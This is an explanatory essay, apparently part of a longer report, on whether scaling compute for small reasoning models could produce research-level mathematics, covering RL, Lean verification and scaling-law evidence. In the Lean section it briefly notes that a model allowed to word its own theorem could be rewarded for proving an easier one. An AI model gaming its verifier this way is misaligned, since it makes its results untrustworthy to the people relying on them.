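# Would Scaling Compute on a Small Reasoning Model Produce Research-Level Mathematics?

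## What exactly is being claimed?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in 2024. Such models have since improved at mathematics as developers have spent more compute on them (the arithmetic that computers perform while a model trains or works). According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through this kind of training, and the advance stands out on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. Mathematics has many such problems.

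The claim is that a small reasoning model, given more and more compute, will eventually do the work of a research mathematician. "Small" here means up to about 30 billion parameters, though most of the cases that matter involve models with 8 billion or fewer. The claim can mean two quite different things, depending on whether the model itself can be made larger. "Research" is also vague, and could mean anything from answering a hard exam question to developing a new theory.

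### How a reasoning model comes about

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The network generates text by combining its input with the parameters to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so their compute per token depends on the number of these "active" parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters, all active, therefore uses about 8 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, while a model with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 trillion. The small model can generate about 250 tokens with the compute the large one needs for a single token.

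Suppose a shop takes 20 per cent off a coat, tax then adds 20 per cent to the reduced price, and the customer pays £96. What was the original price? The answer is £100, which the discount reduces to £80 and the tax raises to £96. A tempting wrong answer is £96, because the two percentages seem to cancel.

Pre-training first exposes a model to problems of this sort. The model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model. Given the coat problem, a base model may continue with a worked solution, since its training text contained many, or with another exercise, or with a confidently stated wrong answer, such as £96. Suppose it reaches the correct answer, £100, in two out of eight attempts.

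Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from those eight attempts. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus the average, which gives +0.75 for each of the two correct attempts and −0.25 for each of the six wrong ones. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, and the procedure repeats this for many thousands of problems. If all eight attempts fail, however, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A primer by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, with a reward for the final answer and none for the quality of the steps. An attempt with two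 mistakes that cancelled out would have received the full reward, but the long chains of reasoning still appeared.

The third kind of compute is test-time compute, which the model uses to answer a particular question, usually without changing its parameters. The model may first write £96, check that answer and get the wrong result (£96 falls to £76.80 and rises to £92.16), then work backwards (96 divided by 1.2 is 80, and 80 divided by 0.8 is 100). Or it may answer sixteen times and return the most common result. Before RL, using more test-time compute did not help much. Epoch AI points out that GPT-4 and its contemporaries gained little from instructions to think for longer.

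### Verifiers, and Lean in particular

A verifier is whatever decides whether an answer or proof is correct. It may be a stored answer, a program, another model or a person. The time and money each check takes matter a great deal, because RL needs huge numbers of checks. Epoch AI contrasts mathematics with training a robot arm, where a single attempt can take several minutes. A verifier is also useful after training, because a thousand attempts with one correct proof among them don't help much unless something can pick that proof out.

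An answer to the coat problem can be checked against a stored number. That doesn't work for "prove that there are infinitely many primes", where the proof is the answer, or for an open problem, where nobody has an answer to store. Lean matters so much here because it can check a proof without a stored answer.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, together with a program that checks them. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses odd numbers as an example in his talk *Lean* (2026). A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, one has to supply the k that works for the square. Since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, that number is 2k² + 2k, and Lean confirms that both sides are equal. A larger proof is a very long chain of steps as explicit as these.

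A small program called the kernel makes the final check. *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian's (2026) notes for a course at MIT, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It therefore doesn't matter whether a proof came from a professor or from a language model that often invents lemmas. The kernel could contain a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

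A case from November 2026 shows how much such a verification covers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, the company's model. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They had made four checks:

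1. The hypothesis as it stands in Mathlib is the right statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Alpöge's code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

The first and third items concern the statement, and a proof checker alone cannot settle them. Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim at the top of a file, but it cannot confirm that this claim is the famous problem, as the Hindustan Times noted in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, published before the certification. This also matters in training, because a model that can choose its own wording of a theorem can be rewarded for proving something easier.

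### Spending more on a model that stays small

There are four main ways to do it, and none of them adds a parameter.

One can pre-train the model on more text. As Epoch AI explains, a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one trained on less, and it takes less compute to run. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as generating text does, so training our 4-billion-parameter model takes about 24 billion FLOP per token, and training on ten times as much text takes ten times the compute.

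The second option is more RL. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the field was "very early on the scaling curve" for RL and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, as quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Those amounts were for large models, when the method was new. *CoScale-RL* (2026) applied the idea to a model of only 0.5 billion parameters, increasing data and compute together. The model learned from problems it previously could not solve, and its results improved significantly on four sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500, a collection of competition questions for school pupils. This is real progress for such a small model, but it is still far from research-level mathematics.

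The third is to use more compute when the model answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as widespread among developers. The simplest technique is to make the model reason for longer. In *s1* (2025), the researchers did this by appending the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, and scores rose with the extra compute. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* describes two other techniques. The model can revise its own drafts over several rounds, or a second model can grade partial solutions and guide a search among them.

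The last method is test-time training, which updates the model's parameters while it works on one particular problem. In the coat example, the model would practise on versions of the question with other prices and percentages, a verifier would check its answers, and the model would then return to the original question.

A small model's reported training compute can understate the compute behind its results. The model in *s1* took only 26 minutes to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, but its 1,000 training examples contained reasoning written by a Google model, Gemini Thinking Experimental. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model is called distillation. It is a legitimate way to improve a small model because it doesn't make the model bigger, but the 26 minutes exclude the compute Google used to develop Gemini. A small model's performance after distillation is also weak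 evidence of how much it could have improved by learning from its own attempts.

### Two readings of the claim

The fixed-size reading is that a model that stays small would reach research level if its developers applied enough compute to it in the ways just described. The scaled-recipe reading is that a method that works on a small model would reach research level if size, data and compute all grew. In this second reading, the small model is used to test the method with relatively little compute and isn't expected to produce research-level mathematics itself.

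Suppose a laboratory finds an RL method that raises a 1-billion-parameter model's score on a set of hard problems from 10 to 30 per cent, and the laboratory then gets a hundred times the compute. One team trains the same model for a hundred times as long, and its score stalls at 40 per cent. Another team applies the method to a much larger model, which scores 80 per cent. The larger model's score supports the scaled recipe, but it isn't evidence that the small model could reach 80 per cent. The small model's stall is evidence against the fixed-size reading but not against the scaled recipe, because the model's size may have caused the limit.

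Published curves can blur the difference between giving a small model more compute and enlarging the model as compute grows. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size grew as a power law in training compute, so a line through the best result at every budget runs through bigger and bigger models. It also cites Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who found that model size and data should grow at an equal pace in pre-training. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a hundredfold budget means ten times the parameters and ten times the text. A model of 4 billion parameters becomes one of 40 billion, which is no longer small. Extending such a line therefore gives a forecast for models that grow with compute. A forecast for a fixed-size model needs a curve along which the parameter count never changes, and even that curve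 may flatten.

The reverse inference is more reliable. If a small model reached research level, it would be surprising if a larger one with the same training and more compute did not. The fixed-size reading is therefore the stronger claim, and much of the evidence people offer for it supports only the scaled recipe.

### What counts as research-level

"Research-level" can set the bar at three heights.

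The first standard is solving a hard, unpublished problem with a checkable answer. A specialist writes a question that would take a colleague days to solve and has a definite answer, such as a large integer. The specialist publishes neither the question nor the answer, to keep them out of models' training data. The problem may require knowledge as deep as that in a research paper, but the specialist already knows the answer and knows that existing tools are enough to find it.

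The second bar is an open problem that others have posed. The target is fixed, but nobody knows the answer or even whether present methods suffice. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project, listed in Lean FRO's timeline, catalogues open conjectures already stated in Lean. Open problems vary enormously in difficulty. Some have received little attention, while the Riemann Hypothesis has resisted every attempt to prove it. Erdős Problem 1196 had been open for 60 years when a 23-year-old, working with ChatGPT and Lean, solved it in early 2026; the computation took little more than 80 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Even the boldest forecasts tend to stay at this bar, where someone else supplies the statement. In its early primer, Epoch AI gave a roughly 3-in-5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI could take an arbitrary mathematical statement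 and prove or disprove it within 30 days, more reliably than any human mathematician.

To clear the third bar, a system has to choose the questions and build the theory, and no existing verifier can assess that work. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that a journal considers both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. He said Lean can't help with the second judgment, since it will certify even a trivial statement such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. RL on checkable answers has no obvious way to reward taste.

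A recent search for elliptic curves illustrates the boundary between the second bar and the third. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank counts its independent families of solutions in fractions. The record rank was 29 in 2024, and by November 2026 searches that relied heavily on AI had raised it to 32 after checking some 10 billion billion curves, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. All the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. But Blair Butler, one of the searchers, thought that settling whether ranks can grow without limit would take "some kind of genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes saw no sign that any person or machine had one.

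Later sections state which bar each result meets. By late 2026, frontier systems of undisclosed size have met the second bar, including the internal OpenAI model behind the results on open problems released in October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The remaining dispute is about whether a small model could meet it too, and how much of the success compute explains. More compute is not the only possible explanation. OpenAI's o1 did far better on competition mathematics than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new way of training that didn't use much more training compute.

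## Why expect mathematical ability to rise predictably with compute?

The expectation is older than reasoning models. It comes from experiments in which neural networks improved along smooth curves as researchers gave them more compute. Applied to mathematics, the argument has four premises:

1. A model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, so small experiments can forecast the results of large ones.
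2. Scores on reasoning problems follow the error. A model that predicts text better also solves more problems.
3. Mathematics supplies cheap checks, so a model can go on learning from its own attempts after the solutions written by people run out.
4. Research problems lie further along the same curve. They are harder than competition problems in much the way that competition problems are harder than homework.

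If all four premises hold, producing research mathematics only requires paying for enough compute. The argument depends most on the claim that research problems lie on the same curve as competition problems. Experiments can test the other premises, at least over the range of compute already tried, but a curve fitted to competition scores includes no data on research problems. Research may need something that competitions never test, such as months of work on a question that may have no answer. In that case, even a perfect competition score would be little indication of how much more a model had to improve to do research.

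The fixed-size reading has an extra difficulty, because the error has to keep falling in a model that never grows.

### The limit on a model that stays small

The usual measure of error is the loss, and a lower loss is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

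Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
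- A/Nᵃ is the penalty for having only N parameters. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/Dᵇ is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens, with B and b in the same roles.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. If N is fixed at 4 billion and D grows without limit, the last term shrinks to nothing but the middle term doesn't change. Four billion to the power 0.34 is about 1,840, and 406.4 divided by 1,840 is 0.22, so the loss never falls below 1.69 + 0.22 = 1.91. The same calculation gives a limit of 1.74 for a model with 400 billion parameters, which the smaller model can't reach by training on more text.

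In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published plot and found that the formula, with its published constants, fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded the constants too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. With the new constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085, b = 0.366), the two floors rise to about 2.04 and 1.86, but the gap between them hardly changes. The gap is also similar for a different collection of web pages, where the constants fitted in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) give floors of about 2.08 and 1.91.

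The benefit of extra text becomes small well before the loss reaches its floor. On the Epoch constants, our 4-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.25 after 80 billion tokens, 2.13 after 800 billion, 2.08 after 8 trillion and 2.05 after 80 trillion. Its floor is 2.04, which a model twice the size would reach after about 5 trillion tokens.

All of this is extrapolation, since no model in the fit had 400 billion parameters or saw unlimited text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further the predicted runs exceed the fitted ones in compute. I trust the general shape of the curve more than the second decimal place of the losses it predicts.

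Until a small model reaches the floor on its loss, training it on more text can make up for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Their ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often go far beyond it with small models.

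### From loss to mathematics

A gap of 0.17 in the loss means that the larger model, on average, gives the correct next token nearly a fifth more probability. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that compounds to make the correct text tens of millions of times more probable. We can't convert either figure into a number of problems solved.

One reason is that the loss is an average over every kind of text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) notes that performance on a task depends instead on the probability of the right answer given the question. To solve the coat problem, a model must assign a higher probability to £100 than to £96. It could lower its average loss by learning the names of footballers and still answer £96. The paper adds that model size and other factors may also affect the answer when the training text contains nothing like the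 question. Research problems are questions of this kind.

The choice of training text also matters. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that two models trained with equal compute on different text can score differently on the same task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task scores closely followed a straight-line law in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The link between loss and capability is much tighter when the training text stays the same, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that it then holds even across changes of scale and architecture.

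The evidence for mathematics is fairly favourable. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) found across several model families that pre-training loss was a better indicator of mathematical ability than parameter count. Accuracy rose roughly linearly as the loss fell, within the range studied. But general ability does not always predict mathematical ability. Anthropic's Claude models have tended to do worse in mathematics than their general scores would suggest, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, although the gap may be narrowing.

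So the floor for a 4-billion-parameter model limits how well it predicts text, and its mathematical ability could have a different limit. The formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning or long reasoning, which change what a model does with its predictions. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. But the formula does imply that smoothly falling pre-training loss is not evidence that a small model will improve forever.

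### Early evidence from proofs and board games

Polu and Sutskever (2020), researchers at OpenAI, treated proof as a game that a program could learn. Their paper, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, compared it to Go. In both, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded and generate new data to learn from. AlphaZero had already used these two properties to master board games by playing against itself.

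Their system, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof language with far smaller steps than Lean's. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for instance, the prover can look for some number B such that 3 + 2 = B and B = 5. A mechanical search has trouble finding a useful B, because it could be almost anything. The language model proposes 4 + 1, which leaves two easier goals, and a checker throws out any step that doesn't follow. The search then repeats this for each new goal. Polu and Sutskever measured the share of about 1,000 held-back theorems that the system could prove, and they varied one ingredient at a time:

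| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From 160 million to 700 million parameters | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| From 700 million to 1.5 billion parameters | 42.6% | 42.4% |
| Pre-training on web text, code and mathematics (700 million) | 31.6% | 42.6% |
| Two rounds of learning from its own proof searches (700 million) | 42.6% | 47.2% |
| From 2 attempts per theorem to 32 (700 million) | 42.9% | 56.5% |

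On a separate final test, GPT-f proved 56.2 per cent of the theorems, against 21.2 per cent for the previous best system. The model had well under a billion parameters and improved through better training text, practice and repeated attempts. But each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before, with successive gains of 4.4, 4.0, 2.8 and 2.5 percentage points. Making the model bigger had also stopped helping. Polu and Sutskever weren't sure why, but they suspected that the library, with only some 38,000 proofs, was too small for a bigger model to benefit. People had already proved every theorem in the test, so none of this was research, although the Metamath community accepted 23 proofs from GPT-f that were shorter than its own.

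The cleanest scaling curves come from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Once past the beginner stage, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points (the rating scale chess players use) for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted on small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones, which suggests that the harder problems followed the same trend but needed more compute.

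Jones also measured how well training compute could replace test-time compute, which an AlphaZero agent uses to search ahead before each move. Ten times as much training allowed about fifteen times less search at the same playing strength, so an agent that had needed to examine 300 positions per move then needed only 20. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less test-time compute than training compute. His eventual explanation was that search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it in all of them.

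This trend may not hold for a model that stays small, however, because the smooth line in Jones's results joins the best agents at every level of compute, and those agents came in many sizes. Each agent improved for a while and then levelled off, and its gains from extra search also flattened. Neumann and Gros found comparable laws for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), again with a best network size for each amount of compute.

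The difficulty of Hex is also unusually easy to adjust, because an experimenter can add a row to the board without changing the rules. Nobody knows how to move from a competition problem to an open conjecture in equal steps. Jones warned that the smooth scaling with compute might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

### What cheap checks might make possible

AlphaZero never ran out of games to train on, but the supply of mathematical problems with known answers is finite. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025) that this obstacle can be overcome. The system he had in mind would return a formal proof or disproof of a problem within a couple of hours, as long as a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. He considered this a serious possibility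 within four to eight years, even if AI does not speed up AI research.

His main reason was verifiability. Where automatic checks were cheap, as in board games and video games, it had taken relatively little research to produce superhuman AI. Mathematics had also moved extraordinarily fast, from struggling with primary-school sums to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, in four years. To go beyond people, though, a model can't rely on a fixed set of problems that people have solved. Hilton thought that two ingredients, together with sufficient scale, would be enough:

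- **Automatic problem generation.** The problems have to be varied enough to cover the mathematics that people care about, and they have to come in fine gradations of difficulty, so that some attempts succeed.
- **Reliable translation into formal language.** Problems would start out in ordinary mathematical prose, which captures what mathematicians find interesting, and a system would turn them and their solutions into something a program can check. Hilton saw this as essentially a coding problem, laborious for people but well suited to AI.

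A commenter in the same thread doubted that the translation was necessary, guessing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had achieved their IMO results with AI systems that had become better at checking informal proofs. If such checkers keep improving along with the provers, formal language may be optional, since mathematicians have mostly got better at proving things by reading each other's prose. Hilton agreed about the IMO results but suspected that the results still depended on known answers or reference solutions, which don't exist for problems beyond human ability. He also thought, though he wasn't confident, that machine-learning systems are less robust than people by default.

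I think this disagreement depends on how often the checker is wrong, which matters most for weak models. Suppose an informal checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. A strong model that proves a theorem in half its attempts will get about one false proof accepted for every thousand correct ones. A small model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will get about ten false proofs accepted for every correct one, so RL will mostly reward false proofs. Lean's kernel avoids this problem, but experts would still have to vet the formal statements, and they can't do that for millions of generated problems.

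Neither side of the exchange discussed small models. Hilton's "sufficient scale" lets a developer use as large a model as necessary, so his argument supports the scaled-recipe reading. Perfect checks don't remove the limits of size, since Jones's agents levelled off at Hex even though every game has an undisputed winner. Another commenter had gathered from mathematicians that the bottleneck is often deciding what to prove, which is the third bar for research-level work.

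### A forecast that missed by 24 orders of magnitude

One early attempt to extrapolate language models' mathematical performance was badly wrong. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a final answer that a program could check. On a small sample, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40 per cent and a three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90 per cent. The best language model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues projected that reaching 40 per cent would take about 10³⁵ parameters.

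The figure of about 10³⁵ parameters is easy to reproduce from two GPT-2 scores. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9 per cent, and the smallest, with a fifteenth as many, scored 5.4 per cent. The fifteenfold increase in size therefore raised the score by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9 to 40 per cent takes 26 tenfold increases, which multiplies 1.5 billion parameters by 10²⁶ to give about 10³⁵.

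Professional forecasters were only a little more hopeful. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the dataset, ran a forecasting contest with prize money and reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3 per cent.

It came from Minerva, a set of Google models that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made by training existing PaLM models further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step. It could also answer each problem many times (64 times for the largest model and 256 for the others) and return the most common answer. The scores on MATH were:

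| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the 62-billion-parameter model passed 40 per cent, with roughly 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than the projection called for. Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed that the trend would continue, and they said that mathematics would need new algorithms. Their paper contained hints that the trend was fragile. Extra pre-training on mathematical exercises had made a model with 0.1 billion parameters as good as one 130 times larger. But asking GPT-2 to write out its steps had lowered its score from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent, so nobody could have predicted from that experiment how valuable written steps would soon become.

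This is evidence against the view that small models will stall. The nearly flat curve described only one training recipe, and a better recipe produced much higher scores. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters were also less of an obstacle than they appeared. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured 84.9 per cent on MATH-500, a subset of the same dataset, for a model of about that size that had learned from DeepSeek's R1. The problems had been public for years, so some of the gain may come from the model having seen them, but surely not most of it.

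This still doesn't show that mathematical ability rises predictably with compute. Training on mathematical text, writing out steps and voting among answers broke the trend, and none of these was a variable in the 2021 forecast. Larger models still did better in every column of Minerva's results. If a small model does reach research mathematics, the record of progress on MATH suggests that changes of method will be a major reason. A forecast that simply adds compute to today's method could be as wrong as the 2021 forecast, but too optimistic instead of too pessimistic.

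## What do the training curves of reasoning models show?

The first public scaling curves for RL had no numbers on the compute axis. A large study with a fitted equation followed in 2025. In that study, a model with 8 billion parameters kept improving predictably for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip) but was levelling off at a score of about 65 per cent.

### The first plots: o1, o3 and R1

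The early plots used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for the strongest American high-school students. It has 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed o1's accuracy on AIME climbing smoothly as RL compute grew. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each step of the same length multiplied compute by the same factor. The finished model averaged 74 per cent on the 2024 exams with a single attempt at each problem, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o.

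In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported that its next model, o3, had used another order of magnitude of training compute and still showed clear gains. A launch chart plotted both models on one rising line. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord read the chart as showing AIME scores rising from about 26 per cent to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or 15 to 16 points for every tenfold increase. The presenters never explained what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI inferred that it was RL compute alone, since a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute could hardly have scored 25 per cent on AIME.

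DeepSeek's paper on R1 has a similar plot, in which accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, according to Epoch AI. None of the three models, o1, o3 and R1, was small, although OpenAI published no parameter counts for o1 or o3. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

How much RL did it take to get these gains? Epoch AI estimated the compute for three models whose developers had released enough detail:

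| Model | Parameters | RL compute (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 253 billion | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 14 billion | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

These estimates are rough. For Phi-4, Microsoft's RL run had 90 steps, each with eight attempts at 64 problems, or about 46,000 attempts in all. Epoch AI judged by eye from a graph that an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, which gives 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The share for R1 is uncertain too. By DeepSeek's own figures, RL for R1-Zero, a sibling model trained without worked examples, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of pre-training.

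Phi-4-reasoning had first learned from the output of OpenAI's o3-mini, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra from R1's. The figures leave out the compute used to train o3-mini and R1, as the 26 minutes in *s1* did, so the last row doesn't show that a small model needs hardly any RL. Epoch AI concluded that a good benchmark score is a poor guide to how much RL a model has had.

### A curve that levels off

The line through o1 and o3 must bend somewhere, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to find where the bend comes and whether the early part of a run can predict it. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

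R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

- R(C) is the score after RL compute C.
- R₀ is the score at the start.
- A is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches but never passes.
- M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B is the exponent, which sets how steeply the curve climbs around the midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, with an asymptote of 60 per cent and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. The scores for two values of the exponent would be:

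| GPU-hours | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 60.0% |

With an exponent of 1, the tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 3. With a higher exponent, the model reaches 60 per cent sooner but still doesn't exceed it. Someone with only the scores at 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours could easily have drawn a straight line through them and expected 73 per cent at a million.

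Khatri and colleagues took their training problems from a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, and held back 1,000 for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and its score was the average share of correct attempts. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000, and the new scores fell close to the prediction. Fitted curves also predicted later scores well for a set of shorter runs, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, and for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave asymptotes within 1.5 points of one another, so differences of less than about 2 points mean little.

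Doubling the compute is a modest extrapolation, but the longest run did test whether the fitted curve could predict a slowdown. On the fitted values (A = 64.5 per cent, M = 10,909, B = 1.70), the doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours brought about 13 per cent of the model's total gain, and the next doubling brought only 5 per cent. A straight-line extrapolation would not have predicted that drop. The same values imply that a further tenfold increase, to a million GPU-hours, would add less than 1.5 points.

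The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the equation. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual form for pre-training, to the same first half of the run, its asymptote was 100 per cent, which implies that the small model would eventually have solved everything. Leaving out some of the earliest points lowered that asymptote to 74 per cent, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 64.5. However, their fitting program only tried asymptotes between 45 and 80 per cent for the S-curve, so it could not have produced 100. The second half of the run is better evidence for a ceiling, because the score levelled off near 65 per cent.

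### What moves the ceiling

The equation holds for one model, one set of training problems and one training recipe. Khatri and colleagues changed the recipe piece by piece and found that some changes raised the asymptote, while others only helped the model approach it faster.

One of the largest gains came from reducing rounding error. RL systems often use one program to generate the attempts and another to update the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so even small discrepancies harm training. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 52 to 61 per cent. Another gain came from changing the rule that limits each token's influence on an update. A common rule, DAPO, excludes some tokens whose probabilities have already shifted a long way, whereas its replacement,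 CISPO, caps their weight but keeps them in the update.

Longer reasoning, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard recipe | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| The same, with room for about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| The same as the first, with batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
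| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Longer reasoning and larger batches both made the model learn more slowly at first but perform better later. A laboratory that compared training recipes after a few thousand GPU-hours would have rejected both changes.

Other choices, such as how to average the reward over a batch and how to discourage overlong answers, mostly affected speed. The paper is inconsistent about the choice of problems and the method of coordinating the two programs. Its abstract lists both as mainly affecting speed, but in the detailed results both raised the asymptote. This may be partly because the improvements overlap. Once all of them were in place, undoing any single one changed the asymptote by no more than the 2-point margin of error, even for the arithmetic fix that had earlier added 9 points.

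Some training recipes become unstable before their performance levels off. A version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers exceeded the length limit. Runs usually deteriorated when the limit cut off 10 to 15 per cent of answers, and the larger model was less prone to this.

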